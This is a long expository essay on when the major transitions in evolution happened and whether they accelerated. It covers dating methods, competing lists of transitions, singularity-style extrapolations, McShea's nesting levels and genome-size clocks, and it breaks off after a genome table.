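# The timing of the major transitions in evolution, and whether they come faster and faster

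## The major transitions and the question of their timing

The major transitions in evolution are events that changed how living things store information and pass it on to their offspring. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up a short list of them in 1995, in their book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and a paper in *Nature*. The list starts with molecules that copied themselves and ends with human language. Biologists have mostly used it to ask how each transition happened. A separate question is when they happened, and whether the gaps between them have grown shorter.

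In a 1992 letter, Maynard Smith proposed the book to Szathmáry and told him that nobody could write it alone, according to a profile of Szathmáry by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO, 2020). In Web of Stories' *Major transitions in evolution*, an April 1997 interview, Maynard Smith credited Szathmáry with the chemistry and molecular biology, and himself with a fair knowledge of animal behaviour and societies. The two men wanted to explain the growth of complexity. Some lineages have become far more complex over three and a half billion years, while bacteria have stayed small and still flourish, so natural selection alone does not seem to guarantee an increase. They proposed that the complex lineages had passed through a series of changes in heredity.

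In his paper *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which shares its title with the book, the philosopher Samir Okasha quotes their definition that a major transition involves a "change in the way that information is stored and transmitted". Information here means whatever offspring inherit that makes them resemble their parents, which for most organisms is chiefly the sequence of chemical letters in their DNA. Such changes matter because they alter what can evolve afterwards. For example, *Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains that organisms with chromosomes could build up networks of genes, which loose molecules could not have done.

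Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also noticed that in many of their transitions, things that could once reproduce independently became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger. The mitochondria in human cells descend from free-living bacteria but would now die outside the cell, as Mark Pagel noted in his review of the book, *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (Times Higher Education, 1995). Some biologists have since used this feature to define major transitions more narrowly. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) require both this feature and a relative lack of conflict inside the larger unit. They count only transitions that lead to a new form of individual, so they leave out the genetic code, sex and language, which are all on the 1995 list.

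### The eight transitions

The list begins with replicators. Richard Dawkins introduced the term to generalise the idea of a gene, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). A replicator makes copies of itself, the copies occasionally contain errors, and later copies repeat the errors. That is enough for natural selection to start, since some variants will copy themselves faster or last longer than others.

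The earliest replicators were presumably molecules loose in water or stuck to a mineral surface. In the first transition, they became enclosed in compartments, the forerunners of cells. A compartment that grows and splits passes on a set of different molecules together, whereas a loose molecule leaves copies only of itself. The molecules in a compartment therefore share the same fate, or "sink or swim together", as Maynard Smith put it in Web of Stories' *Examples of major transitions in evolution*.

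At first, the genes inside a compartment still copied themselves separately. A gene that copied quickly could crowd out its neighbours, and when the compartment split, one half might by chance receive no copy of a gene it needed. The second transition tied the genes end to end into chromosomes, so they were all copied together. A longer strand takes longer to copy, but Szathmáry (2015) reports in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* that chromosomes still spread in models of early cells, because they suppress competition among the genes and keep complementary genes in the same offspring.

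The third transition produced the genetic code. Many biologists think that early life used RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, both to carry the hereditary sequence and, when folded into the right shape, to work as an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. Later DNA took over the storage and proteins took over most of the chemistry. The code connects the two through a set of rules by which each group of three letters stands for one of the amino acids that make up a protein. Szathmáry calls the old system iconic, because copying an RNA enzyme reproduces the working molecule itself, and the new one symbolic, because a stretch of DNA stands for a protein that it does not resemble.

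All cells up to this point were prokaryotes, small cells without a nucleus. Bacteria are prokaryotes, and so are the archaea, which look much like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Animals, plants, fungi and amoebae are eukaryotes. A eukaryotic cell keeps its chromosomes inside a nucleus and contains organelles, which are to the cell roughly what organs are to a body. Shalizi points out in *Major Transitions Minor*, his review of the popular version of the book, that two kinds of organelle, the mitochondria and the chloroplasts, have their own DNA. They have it because they were once separate organisms. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) write in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the eukaryotic cell most likely came from the union of an archaeal host with a bacterium that lived inside it. In this fourth transition, a cell began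 to inherit together the genomes of two different ancestors.

The fifth transition was the origin of sex, which gave offspring information from two parents rather than the single parent of a clone.

The sixth transition led from protists, which are single-celled eukaryotes, to animals, plants and fungi. A liver cell and a skin cell in the same person have practically the same DNA, but a liver cell divides into more liver cells because it passes on a record of which genes are switched on along with its DNA. Biologists call this epigenetic inheritance, and Okasha notes that without it cells could not have specialised and divided the labour of a body among them. In an animal, only the eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, so a liver cell's line ends when the animal dies.

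Something similar happened one level up in the seventh transition, from solitary animals to colonies with castes that do not reproduce, such as those of ants, honeybees and termites. A sterile worker's genes reach the next generation only through relatives that breed. Szathmáry's table lists animal signalling and social learning as the new kind of information. This transition fits the definition less closely than the others on the list, because much of this signalling coordinates the members of a colony during their lives and transmits little to their successors.

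Human societies with language come last. In the 1997 interview, Maynard Smith described the result as a dual inheritance system, in which people pass on information through both genes and words.

The Information Philosopher's *The Major Transitions* lists the eight transitions from the authors' later popular book in this order. In the interview, however, Maynard Smith put the genetic code first, before cells, and said that chromosomes "may actually have happened after the origin of cells". The order of the first three transitions is therefore a reconstruction from chemistry and theory. This matters for any argument about timing, because nobody can measure the interval between two events without knowing which came first.

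### How to date an event in the distant past

Absolute dates for ancient life start from radioactive decay in rocks. Uranium-238 decays through a chain of other elements into lead, at a rate that halves any quantity of it in about 4.5 billion years. Zircon, a mineral that crystallises in cooling magma, takes up uranium and almost no lead. Nearly all the lead in an old zircon must therefore come from decay inside the crystal. If P is the number of uranium atoms left, D the number of lead atoms that decay has produced, and λ the decay constant, the age of the crystal is

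t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P).

If a zircon contains one atom of lead from the decay of uranium-238 for every four atoms of uranium-238, it is about 1.4 billion years old. Another isotope, uranium-235, decays several times faster into a different form of lead, so the same crystal provides a second age to check the first.

Fossils usually lie in rock that formed from mud and sand rather than from magma. The grains in that rock eroded from older rock, so their age doesn't give the age of the mud. Geologists instead look for layers of volcanic ash above and below the fossil, and date the zircons that formed close to the time of each eruption. The fossil must be younger than the lower layer and older than the upper one.

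The most direct evidence is a body fossil, the preserved remains of the organism itself. Bones and shells can be plentiful, but a single cell may leave only a flattened wall, which makes it hard to tell what sort of cell it was. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that some early fossils that palaeontologists classify as eukaryotes came from separate unions of bacteria and archaea that died out, not from the lineage that led to living eukaryotes.

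A second kind of evidence is chemical biomarkers, organic molecules that survive in sediment long after the cells that made them are gone. Nearly all eukaryotes make sterols, the family that includes cholesterol, and few bacteria do. Burial turns sterols into more stable compounds called steranes, so steranes in an ancient rock suggest that eukaryotes once lived there. The main worry is contamination, because oil seeps from younger rocks into older ones and drilling equipment carries traces of it.

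A molecular clock needs no fossil of the organism in question. After two lineages split, each accumulates changes in its DNA. If changes arrive at a rate r per site, the number that separates the two lineages after a time T is

K = 2rT,

with the factor of two because both lineages have been changing. Suppose that fossils put one split at 100 million years ago and that the two descendants differ by 0.1 changes per site. The rate is then 0.0005 changes per site per million years, and another pair of species that differ by 0.3 changes per site should have split about 300 million years ago. In practice the rate varies between lineages and over time, so modern methods allow for variation and use many fossils for calibration. Over very long periods there is the further trouble of saturation: the same site changes more than once, later changes hide earlier ones, and the visible differences level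 off. Estimates for the oldest splits consequently come with margins of hundreds of millions of years.

### Minimum ages, stems and crowns

The oldest known fossil of a group gives only a minimum age for the group, because its first members may have been rare or soft-bodied, or the rocks that held them may have eroded away. Mills and colleagues date each event in their timeline by the earliest unequivocal evidence for it, and treat that date as the latest the event could have happened. They add that the more contentious chemical evidence and molecular clocks would give earlier dates.

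The earliest evidence for an event gives only its minimum age, so the interval between two events may be longer or shorter than the evidence suggests. If the earliest evidence is 3 billion years old for one event and 2 billion for the next, the interval appears to be a billion years. The true interval is longer if only the first event predates its evidence, and shorter if only the second does. An apparent change in pace can come entirely from errors of this sort.

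Dates also depend on which part of a lineage they refer to. Biologists call the last common ancestor of a group's living members, and all its descendants, the crown group. The stem consists of the extinct side branches that split off after the group parted from its nearest living relatives but before that ancestor. The nearest living relatives of birds are crocodiles and alligators, and the bird stem includes the dinosaurs, several of which had feathers. Using the oldest crown-group bird to date the origin of feathers would therefore give a date that is much too recent, while using the split from crocodiles would give one that is too early.

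For eukaryotes the choice makes a large difference. According to Mills and colleagues, the oldest eukaryote fossils are about 1.65 billion years old, and the oldest that recognisably belong to the crown group are about 1.05 billion. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes might have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the older fossils.

Transitions are hard to date partly because each one takes time. Szathmáry divides each into phases in which the larger unit forms, maintains itself and evolves further. His sequence for eukaryotes starts with cells that fused and split again, continues with the acquisition of mitochondria, and ends with the nucleus and the modern forms of cell division. These steps have different dates. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* emphasises that simpler organisms continue alongside the more complex ones,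 so the disappearance of the old forms cannot date a transition either.

### Does the list show acceleration?

People who list the great events of the past tend to include many recent ones, because recent events are better documented and seem more important to those who live in their aftermath. Events on such a list will appear to come faster towards the present whether or not anything has accelerated. The well-known series of milestones that converge on a technological singularity may have this bias.

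The 1995 list is less exposed to this objection because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry chose their events by a rule about heredity that does not involve dates. Mills and colleagues insist that the framework is not a compilation of innovations perceived as "important". If evolution accelerates, the intervals between these transitions should shrink too. The test has limited power because eight events give only seven intervals, and the first few involve molecules that left no fossils. Applying the rule also takes some judgement. Even so, the list provides a better test than one made up of milestones chosen for their importance.

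There are four main views about what the dates will show. Some biologists and philosophers think the transitions are too different from one another to form a single series, in which case the intervals between them have no particular meaning. Others think the transitions accelerated because each one made the next come sooner. The "hard steps" view, which began with the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983, holds that human existence depended on a few steps so improbable that most planets would become uninhabitable before all of them happened. On this view, where all the steps did happen in time, they should be spaced roughly evenly. Mills and colleagues argue instead that the environment determined the timing, because certain transitions could not happen until the Earth's surface had changed enough to permit them.

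## Which events count, and the view that they form no single series

The 1995 theory has two criteria for a major transition: a new way to store and transmit information, and the merging of independent reproducers into a larger unit. Some of its eight events meet only one of them, which is the starting point for the view that the transitions form no single series.

Readers of the theory disagree about which criterion matters more. In the abstract of *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), Szathmáry and Maynard Smith mention only the information criterion. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, thinks they considered the shift to joint reproduction most important. David Queller, who reviewed their book in 1997, thought it was really two books. Szathmáry recalls that Queller called them "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began".

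### Which events meet which criterion

In *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, Jablonka and Lamb (2006) sorted the eight events by whether each produced a new higher-level entity. The table combines their sorting with later judgements.

| Transition | New way to store or transmit information? | New kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules in compartments | Yes: a compartment passes on a set of molecules together | Yes |
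| Chromosomes | Yes: linked genes are copied together | Yes |
| Genetic code | Yes: a sequence stands for a protein | No for Jablonka and Lamb and for Herron; yes for Szathmáry |
| Eukaryotic cells | Yes: one cell inherits the genomes of two ancestors | Yes |
| Sex | Yes: offspring inherit from two parents | No for Szathmáry and, in most cases, for Herron; a special case for Jablonka and Lamb |
| Multicellular organisms | Yes: cells inherit which genes are switched on | Yes |
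| Colonies with sterile castes | Weakly: signalling and social learning | Yes |
| Human societies with language | Yes: people pass on information in words | No for Jablonka and Lamb and for Herron; in a limited sense for Szathmáry |

The genetic code and language are the usual examples of events that fail the second criterion, because neither combined existing individuals into a new one. In Jablonka and Lamb's view, each reorganised the inside of an existing individual, which could then use and pass on a new type of information.

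Szathmáry disagrees about the code. He imagines two lineages of early cells whose codes overlap only in part, each covering some amino acids that the other lacks. If the two systems end up in one cell, its proteins come to contain both sets of amino acids, including the enzymes that make the code work. Neither system can then do without the other. The code would pass the second criterion, because two independent systems have become parts of a whole. But this is a reconstruction of events that left no fossils, and most authors who care about individuality still leave the code out.

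Sex is harder to classify. It takes two parents, and a few biologists have argued that the mated pair is therefore a new individual. Herron replies that the partners have separate genetic interests and that the death of one does not usually kill the other. He considers certain anglerfish the most favourable case, because a tiny male fuses permanently with a female and shrinks to little more than a gonad. Even in these species, the female often mates with several males, so the partners' interests do not coincide.

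### Limited and unlimited heredity

The information criterion has its own complication, because a new inheritance system can start out able to transmit very little information. Szathmáry calls heredity limited when a system can transmit only a few types, far fewer than there are individuals in the population, and unlimited when the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived.

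A model cell called the chemoton, which the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti devised, makes the difference easy to see. Jablonka and Lamb describe it as three linked chemical systems: a metabolic cycle, a membrane and a chain molecule that copies itself. If the chain contains only one kind of unit, then chains can differ only in length. A chain of up to 300 units therefore comes in just 300 types. With two kinds of unit, the order of the units matters as well, and the number of different chains exactly 300 units long is

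2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰,

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Selection can then search among variants without ever running out of new ones.

On Szathmáry's account, genetic, epigenetic and linguistic inheritance all began in a limited form and became unlimited later, so anyone dating these transitions has to decide which stage to date. In language, a few words with fixed meanings already transmit something new, but speakers can say indefinitely many things only with syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, which could have appeared much later.

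### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

New individuals also form in more than one way. Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, in which like units join or stay together, from egalitarian ones, in which unlike units combine. Multicellular organisms and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions, while the eukaryotic cell arose through an egalitarian one, because the ancestors of its nuclear and organellar genomes were unrelated, as *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains.

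Relatedness matters because of a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed. West and colleagues use it to explain when an organism should help another at its own expense. If the helper loses C in reproduction, the recipient gains B, and r is their relatedness, then selection favours helping when

rB > C.

The cells of an animal all descend from one fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations r is 1, and a liver cell loses nothing in evolutionary terms by giving up its own reproduction if the eggs or sperm gain more than it gives up. An archaeon and a bacterium have an r of about zero, so no benefit to one can make up for a sacrifice by the other, and each has to gain something for itself.

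Szathmáry notes that fraternal groups benefit first from size and only later from a division of labour, while the partners in an egalitarian transition bring different abilities from the start. Kinship limits conflict in a fraternal group. In an egalitarian one, the partners must share reproduction fairly, because neither can reproduce on behalf of the other. In a lichen, for example, which is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, no fungal cell can give rise to an algal cell. Human societies mix the two patterns, as people cooperate with both relatives and strangers.

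### The 2015 revision

In 2015 Szathmáry cut the list to seven entries: protocells (the compartments of the first transition), the genetic code together with the prokaryotic cell, eukaryotic cells, plastids, multicellularity, eusocial animal societies, and human societies with language. Plastids are the chloroplasts of plants and algae and related organelles. Eusocial animals live in groups with overlapping generations, care for young together, and divide into breeders and helpers.

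Chromosomes and sex lost their separate entries. Szathmáry adopted the division into phases from the biologist Andrew Bourke, and it allowed him to treat chromosomes as the last phase in the origin of protocells. He made sex part of the origin of eukaryotic cells for two reasons. Unlike cells, mating pairs don't become parts of anything larger, and they don't produce mating pairs as offspring. Sex also seems to have arisen at about the same time as the eukaryotic cell, and eukaryotes may have inherited a looser form of it from archaea. He leaves open whether the demotion of sex will last, because nobody yet has a detailed account of how the eukaryotic cell began.

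He counted the origin of plastids as a major transition in its own right because they came much later than mitochondria, in a eukaryotic cell that was already well established. Several eukaryotic lineages appear never to have had them. It would be odd to count the capture of one bacterium as a major transition and ignore a similar capture that led to plants.

Szathmáry adds that the removal of two entries makes the list "less top-heavy". His table runs from the earliest event to the latest, so a top-heavy table has many early entries. The change is harmless as presentation, but it affects a test of acceleration, which measures the balance between early and late entries. Szathmáry has an independent reason for the mergers in his scheme of phases, but neither criterion determines when a step is a separate transition and when it is a phase of another. His entry for language has three phases: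 first words, a simple protolanguage, and syntax. Someone who gave each phase its own entry, as the 1995 list did for compartments and chromosomes, would find three recent transitions close together where he has one.

The revision also introduced two categories, recursive and limited transitions. A recursive transition happens again to its own products. For instance, some eukaryotic cells got their plastids by capturing another eukaryote that already had one. A limited transition has the usual features but has not led to a great diversity of descendants. One of Szathmáry's examples is *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done the same.

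The category of limited transitions creates a problem for dating. Szathmáry describes them as potentially major transitions that have not fully developed, and some may still do so. An event from two billion years ago has had much more time to produce a large group of descendants than one from 60 million years ago. If a transition counts as major only once it has had large consequences, the list will tend to leave out recent ones, which would hide any acceleration. Lists of milestones tend to have the opposite bias, including too many recent events.

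### Rival lists

Jablonka and Lamb accept the information criterion and think it admits a ninth event, the origin of the nervous system. Nerves changed how cells in a body communicate and what kind of individual an animal is. They also led to a new type of heredity, in which animals learn behaviour from one another and pass it on. The proposal follows from Jablonka and Lamb's definition of information, which covers anything whose form a receiver can respond to in a useful way, whether or not it involves DNA.

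It is hard to add only one event to the list. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* proposes five major transitions in the history of nervous systems, from the diffuse nerve nets of jellyfish to the human brain, each of which made new kinds of cognition possible. All five fall within the history of animals, so including them would put more events at the recent end of the list. The same paper warns that such proposals vary widely in their theoretical basis and tend to favour whatever makes humans unique.

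Complaints of this kind go back to McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*. They begin with the old idea of a Great Chain of Being, a ladder from lower organisms to higher ones, and ask whether any objective property increases from bacterium to protist to animal. Such a property would give the transitions what they call theoretical unity. Herron reports their conclusion that the 1995 list lacks this unity and needs revision, and quotes their verdict that the framework is "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual". The underlying worry, as Okasha summarises it, is that the idea of a major transition can stretch to include any event that an author considers important enough.

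Many of the critics respond by keeping only transitions in individuality. Okasha favours this because it avoids the murky question of what counts as a new way to transmit information, offers the best hope that the remaining events form a natural kind (a group whose members resemble one another objectively), and suits the search for a general theory of transitions. West and colleagues exclude social aphids because a queen can still breed without her soldiers, and *Melipona* bees because too much conflict remains within the colony. They exclude humans on both grounds, and therefore language as well.

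Herron would count every event that created a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning units on which natural selection can act. This rule excludes the genetic code and language, but it adds many events that other lists omit, such as the origin of colonial animals like the Portuguese man o' war, repeated captures of plastids, and some close partnerships between species. He compares the change to the 2006 redefinition of "planet", which excluded Pluto because astronomers could not consistently keep it without admitting many similar bodies. An event does not have to be important to count. Herron would explain large consequences after the list is complete, so a recent transition can be included before anyone knows what it will lead to.

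Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell, in *Major problems in evolutionary transitions* (2015), think that this leaves out too much. They point to events that changed the chemistry of life and of the planet, mainly the oxygenation of the Earth by organisms that split water for photosynthesis and released oxygen as waste. They also think that the original theory and its successors neglected the acquisition of mitochondria and plastids as metabolic events. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry even left mitochondria out of a comparison of prokaryotes and eukaryotes, because they thought the other distinctive parts of the eukaryotic cell had come first. O'Malley and Powell recommend that biologists explain such turning points through metabolism, the chemical reactions by which organisms obtain energy and materials, but they don't claim that this would unify the list.

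In *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) agree that photosynthesis meets neither of the 1995 criteria, and they propose a separate category for events that transformed whole ecosystems. The date of a transition can differ greatly depending on whether an author dates the new cell or the new ecosystem. Eukaryotic cells, for example, remained minor members of ecosystems dominated by bacteria for about a billion years after their first fossils.

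Herron compares eight lists of major transitions published between 1974 and 2021, including his own. Only three events appear on all of them: eukaryotic cells, multicellularity and eusociality. Language appears on three lists and the genetic code on two. The three shared events give only two intervals, which is too few to establish a trend.

### Can unlike events have a common tempo?

Disunity matters for timing because the interval between two events measures a waiting time only when the second could not have happened without the first. Animals consist of eukaryotic cells, so the interval between the origin of eukaryotic cells and the origin of animals is a waiting time. Human language did not depend on eusocial insect colonies. If those colonies evolved 400 million years after the ancestors of ants and humans separated, and language 550 million years after, the 150 million years between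 them would not measure how long either took to evolve.

Events that happened many times raise another difficulty. Multicellularity arose more than 20 times, according to Szathmáry, while the eukaryotic cell is known to have arisen only once. A list usually gives the earliest known case, and the earliest of many attempts tends to come soon simply because there were many. If 20 lineages each have a constant chance of success and an expected wait of a billion years, the expected wait for the first success among them is

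1,000 million years ÷ 20 = 50 million years.

The short interval would reflect the number of lineages, not faster evolution in any of them. Herron does not think that mixing unique and repeated events makes the category incoherent, since evolution in general contains both. He also points out that nobody knows whether something like eukaryotes would have evolved elsewhere if the actual lineage had failed. Both points are reasonable defences of the category, but they do not make the intervals comparable.

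*Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* describes the major transitions as a mixed collection of events with different causes, and counts only transitions in individuality as a natural kind. Even these include both fraternal cases, such as related cells staying together, and egalitarian cases, such as two unrelated microbes merging. The two types depend on different conditions, so there is no obvious reason why the time one takes should be a guide to the time the other takes.

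Szathmáry replies that the two criteria belong together, and he calls the dual approach "a feature rather than a bug". Anything that evolves by natural selection must multiply and pass on variations, so a theory of how such things change should cover both processes. He adds that nobody claimed that every transition has every feature. Okasha rejects the dual approach but explains the strongest point in its favour, which is that new forms of inheritance often seem necessary for new individuals to develop fully, as with epigenetic inheritance in bodies and signalling in insect colonies.

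Szathmáry finds some individuality in human societies. Grandmothers no longer reproduce but help raise their grandchildren, which he regards as a weak form of eusociality, and groups with different cultures compete. He concedes that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in the purely biological sense.

This is a good reason to study inheritance and individuality in one theory, but it does not give the transitions a common tempo. Acceleration requires a connection between one transition and the next, and this connects two aspects of the same transition. Events of different kinds could still come faster and faster, even without a shared cause, if each made the next more likely, but someone would have to show how that happened. Szathmáry discusses a "transitometer", an instrument that could measure whether a lineage was 20% or 90% of the way through a transition. He thinks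 it might become possible if transitions turn out to behave like phase transitions in physics, such as freezing. No such measure exists at present, and all that the entries have in common is that each has a date.

The objection therefore means that not every interval on the full list can be read as a waiting time. It is weaker against a sequence within one line of descent, where later transitions built on earlier ones.

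### The lists to test

Four lists cover most of the disagreement.

| List | Events | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1995) | Compartments, chromosomes, genetic code, eukaryotic cells, sex, multicellularity, colonies, language | A change in how organisms store and transmit information, often with a new individual |
| Revised (2015) | Protocells, genetic code with prokaryotic cells, eukaryotic cells, plastids, multicellularity, eusocial societies, language | The same two criteria, with some steps merged as phases |
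| Individuality only | Protocells, chromosomes, eukaryotic cells, plastids, multicellularity, eusocial societies, some partnerships between species | A new evolutionary individual |
| Extended | The revised list plus oxygenic photosynthesis and the nervous system | The 2015 criteria, a broader idea of information, and effects on metabolism |

The extended list combines the additions of Jablonka and Lamb with those of O'Malley and Powell. The two pairs argue from different premises and might not accept each other's additions, so the list is useful mainly for checking whether a result depends on a narrow choice of events. The individuality list lacks language, the most recent entry on the other three, so it also shows how much any apparent acceleration depends on that event.

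Each list also has a shorter version limited to events in human ancestry. It leaves out plastids and insect colonies, which arose in lineages that include no human ancestors. The shorter version fits the question of acceleration better, because its events happened one after another in a single lineage, and only events in that lineage could be hard steps towards human existence.

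## The view that the transitions come faster and faster

Supporters of acceleration argue that each new way of transmitting information lets evolution search faster among possible designs, so the next transition comes sooner.

Sex shows how this might work. Suppose two useful mutations arise in different members of a population of clones. No descendant can have both until one of the mutations happens again in the other's line. With sex, a descendant can inherit both within a few generations. Social learning removes the need to wait for a mutation, since an animal can take an afternoon to copy a better way of opening nuts. Language goes further, because a speaker can describe things the listener has never seen.

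Sharov and Gordon (2013) extend the argument to the present in *Life Before Earth*. They name epigenetic memory, primitive minds, brains, language, books, computers and the Internet as additional information-processing systems that sped up the evolution of advanced organisms. They estimate that the functional complexity of humans, roughly the range of useful things people can do, now doubles about every 20 years, while the genome took hundreds of millions of years to double.

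This mechanism would explain how the transitions are connected, which a mere list does not. But faster adaptation may not bring the next transition sooner. Bacteria can divide in under an hour and exchange genes freely, yet they have remained bacteria for over three billion years. Large animals search more slowly in one respect, because their generations last years. The long wait before eukaryotic cells became important raises the same doubt. A new inheritance system brings the next transition closer only if slow search was delaying it.

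### What shrinking intervals imply

Suppose that each interval is r times as long as the one before, where r is a fixed number below 1, and that the latest interval was g. The next interval is then rg, the one after that r²g, and so on. All the future intervals together add up to

g(r + r² + r³ + …) = g·r/(1 − r).

However many transitions are still to come, they all fall within this time after the last one.

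If four events happened 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 million years ago, the intervals between them are 800, 400 and 200 million years, so r is 0.5 and g is 200 million years. The formula puts the limit at 200 × 0.5/0.5 = 200 million years after the last event, which is today. With the same g but an r of 0.9, the limit would be 1,800 million years after the last event, so a modest error in r can change the date by a lot.

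Acceleration alone does not imply a limit. Intervals of 100, 50, 33 and 25 million years, each equal to 100 million divided by its place in the series, keep shrinking, but their sum grows without bound. The sum is finite if the ratio of each interval to the one before it stays clearly below 1. Even then, no physical process can fit infinitely many transitions into a finite time, so the date from the formula is the latest time at which the pattern must break down. The formula does not predict what happens instead.

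### The singularity sequences

Several authors have applied this reasoning to sequences from the distant past to modern technology. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the time between milestones against how long ago they happened. His biological milestones include the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, multicellular organisms, the Cambrian explosion (when, over half a billion years ago, many animal groups rapidly appeared in the fossil record), reptiles, mammals, primates and apes. Later milestones include human ancestors, language, agriculture, writing and computers.

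Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, pooled milestones from many people's lists. Kurzweil used his data, but Modis himself expected the pace of change to peak and then fall. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov built a separate sequence around crises in the biosphere and in human history, starting with the origin of life. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, fitted a simple curve to both the Modis–Kurzweil and the Panov series. On this curve, the rate of milestones is inversely proportional to the time left before a singularity. A fixed r produces the same pattern on average. In both fits, the singularity falls in the first half of this century, but Korotayev interprets it as a turning point after which change slows down.

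The origin of life, eukaryotic cells, multicellularity and language correspond to entries on the criterion-based lists, but reptiles, mammals, primates and apes do not. These are new groups of animals that pass on genes in the same way as their ancestors did, and none of them is a new kind of individual. The Cambrian explosion does not meet the criteria for the same reason. These extra events strongly affect the result because they divide the long gap between the first animals and language into ever shorter intervals. Without them, the sequences would have an interval of more than half a billion years there.

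The date of the predicted singularity adds little support for this view. In the small example, each event is half as old as the one before, so the limit falls exactly on the present. The same happens with any list in which the ages of the events fall by a constant ratio, and the bias towards recent events tends to produce such lists. If someone had written such a list in 1500, the formula would have put the singularity in about 1500.

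### Levels of nesting in the fossil record

The best biological evidence for acceleration comes from Daniel McShea, who later joined Simpson in criticising the 1995 list for its lack of unity. His measure avoids much of that criticism because it uses a single property, the number of levels of parts within wholes. A eukaryotic cell contains what were once prokaryotic cells, an animal contains eukaryotic cells, and a colony such as the Portuguese man o' war contains animals.

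In *The hierarchical structure of organisms*, published in *Paleobiology*, McShea (2001) set out to document this trend with consistent rules. Four major levels give only three intervals, so he needed a finer scale. He divided each major level into three sublevels according to how far the top-level organism had become an individual. A clump of similar cells and a fish are both multicellular, for example, but the fish is much more of an individual and belongs on a higher sublevel. The rules rely on physical form, so palaeontologists can apply them to fossils without knowing how the organism behaved or reproduced.

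McShea then searched the body fossil record for the first organism at each level and sublevel. He was interested in the maximum, the most deeply nested organism on Earth at a given time, so bacteria can remain simple without affecting it. In *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2016), he gave rough dates for the major levels.

| Level | First occurrence | Wait since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
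| Prokaryotic cell | 3.5 billion years ago | – |
| Eukaryotic cell | 2.0 billion years ago | 1,500 million years |
| Multicellular individual | 600 million years ago | 1,400 million years |
| Colony | 480 million years ago | 120 million years |

The first two waits are almost equal, so at this resolution the acceleration depends on the short third one. The sublevels provide more intervals but require more judgement about incomplete fossils, so McShea used two alternative readings of the record. Both showed a long rise in the maximum from the Archean, which ended 2.5 billion years ago, into the early Phanerozoic, which began about 540 million years ago. In a conference abstract from the same year, *Three Provocative Patterns in Hierarchical Evolution*, he reported that waiting times between sublevels fell in only one of the two readings. In one reading, the levels did not arise strictly in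 order.

He called the fall in waiting times tentative until someone had studied possible biases in the fossil record, and he advised readers in the abstract to treat the data "skeptically". Suppose, for example, that three sublevels evolved in soft-bodied animals 900, 750 and 600 million years ago, but left no recognisable fossils until their descendants grew larger and developed hard parts. All three might then first appear in the record between 560 and 520 million years ago, and the waits between them would seem to be about 20 million years instead of 150 million.

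A further difficulty is that the acceleration did not continue. McShea and Changizi (2003), in *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution*, found that new levels arose at an increasing rate until the early Phanerozoic, after which the trend may have slowed or stopped. From the first wait in the table to the third, each wait is on average about 0.28 times as long as the one before. With that ratio and a last interval of 120 million years, the formula predicts that all later levels should have appeared within about 50 million years of the first colony. On McShea's scale, 480 million years have passed without another major level. Language does not qualify as one, because the scale counts nested bodies regardless of how they transmit information.

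### Why nesting might accelerate

Two decades after the fossil study, McShea helped develop an explanation for the pattern. *Applying the Prigogine view of dissipative systems to the major transitions* (De Castro and McShea, 2022) starts from Ilya Prigogine's work on structures that keep their order by using up a flow of energy. One of its examples is a hurricane. Some parcels of warm air happen to move in the same direction, the temperature difference between the ocean and the upper air amplifies their movement, and a large rotating storm develops. The storm then directs the motion of the air inside it.

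They argue that organisms behave in a similar way. Once a structure is complex enough, it can become a component of a larger one. The larger structure can take in and disperse more energy, partly because of its size and partly because the extra level gives it more possible states. They expect the number of levels to rise at an accelerating rate because of positive feedback, in which existing levels help to produce new ones.

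They describe this prediction as consistent with the available data. But McShea had published the pattern long before, so the agreement is a weak test of the theory. The feedback also differs from the information mechanism and would apply only to transitions in individuality.

There is also some evidence against a general upward drive. *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* used family trees of groups that span transitions between levels to compare how often lineages gained and lost hierarchical structure. Most of the analyses could not reject equal rates, and several groups showed a bias towards losses. The highest level reached can still rise without an upward bias. Life began near the lowest possible level, so lineages that change at random have more room above them than below, and a few will reach higher levels than any before. But random change alone gives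 no reason to expect shorter waits between transitions. Shorter waits would require some other factor, such as a growing number of lineages.

### Genome complexity as a clock

Another approach is to measure complexity directly and see how quickly it grew. Total DNA is a poor measure because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do and much of it is repetitive. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, counted only DNA that has a function and does not duplicate other DNA, and estimated this amount for five groups.

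| Group | Approximate age | Functional DNA, in millions of base pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 3.5 billion years | 0.5 |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 to 2.3 billion years | 2.9 |
| Worms | 1 billion years | 73 |
| Fish | 500 million years | 130 |
| Mammals | 125 million years | 480 |

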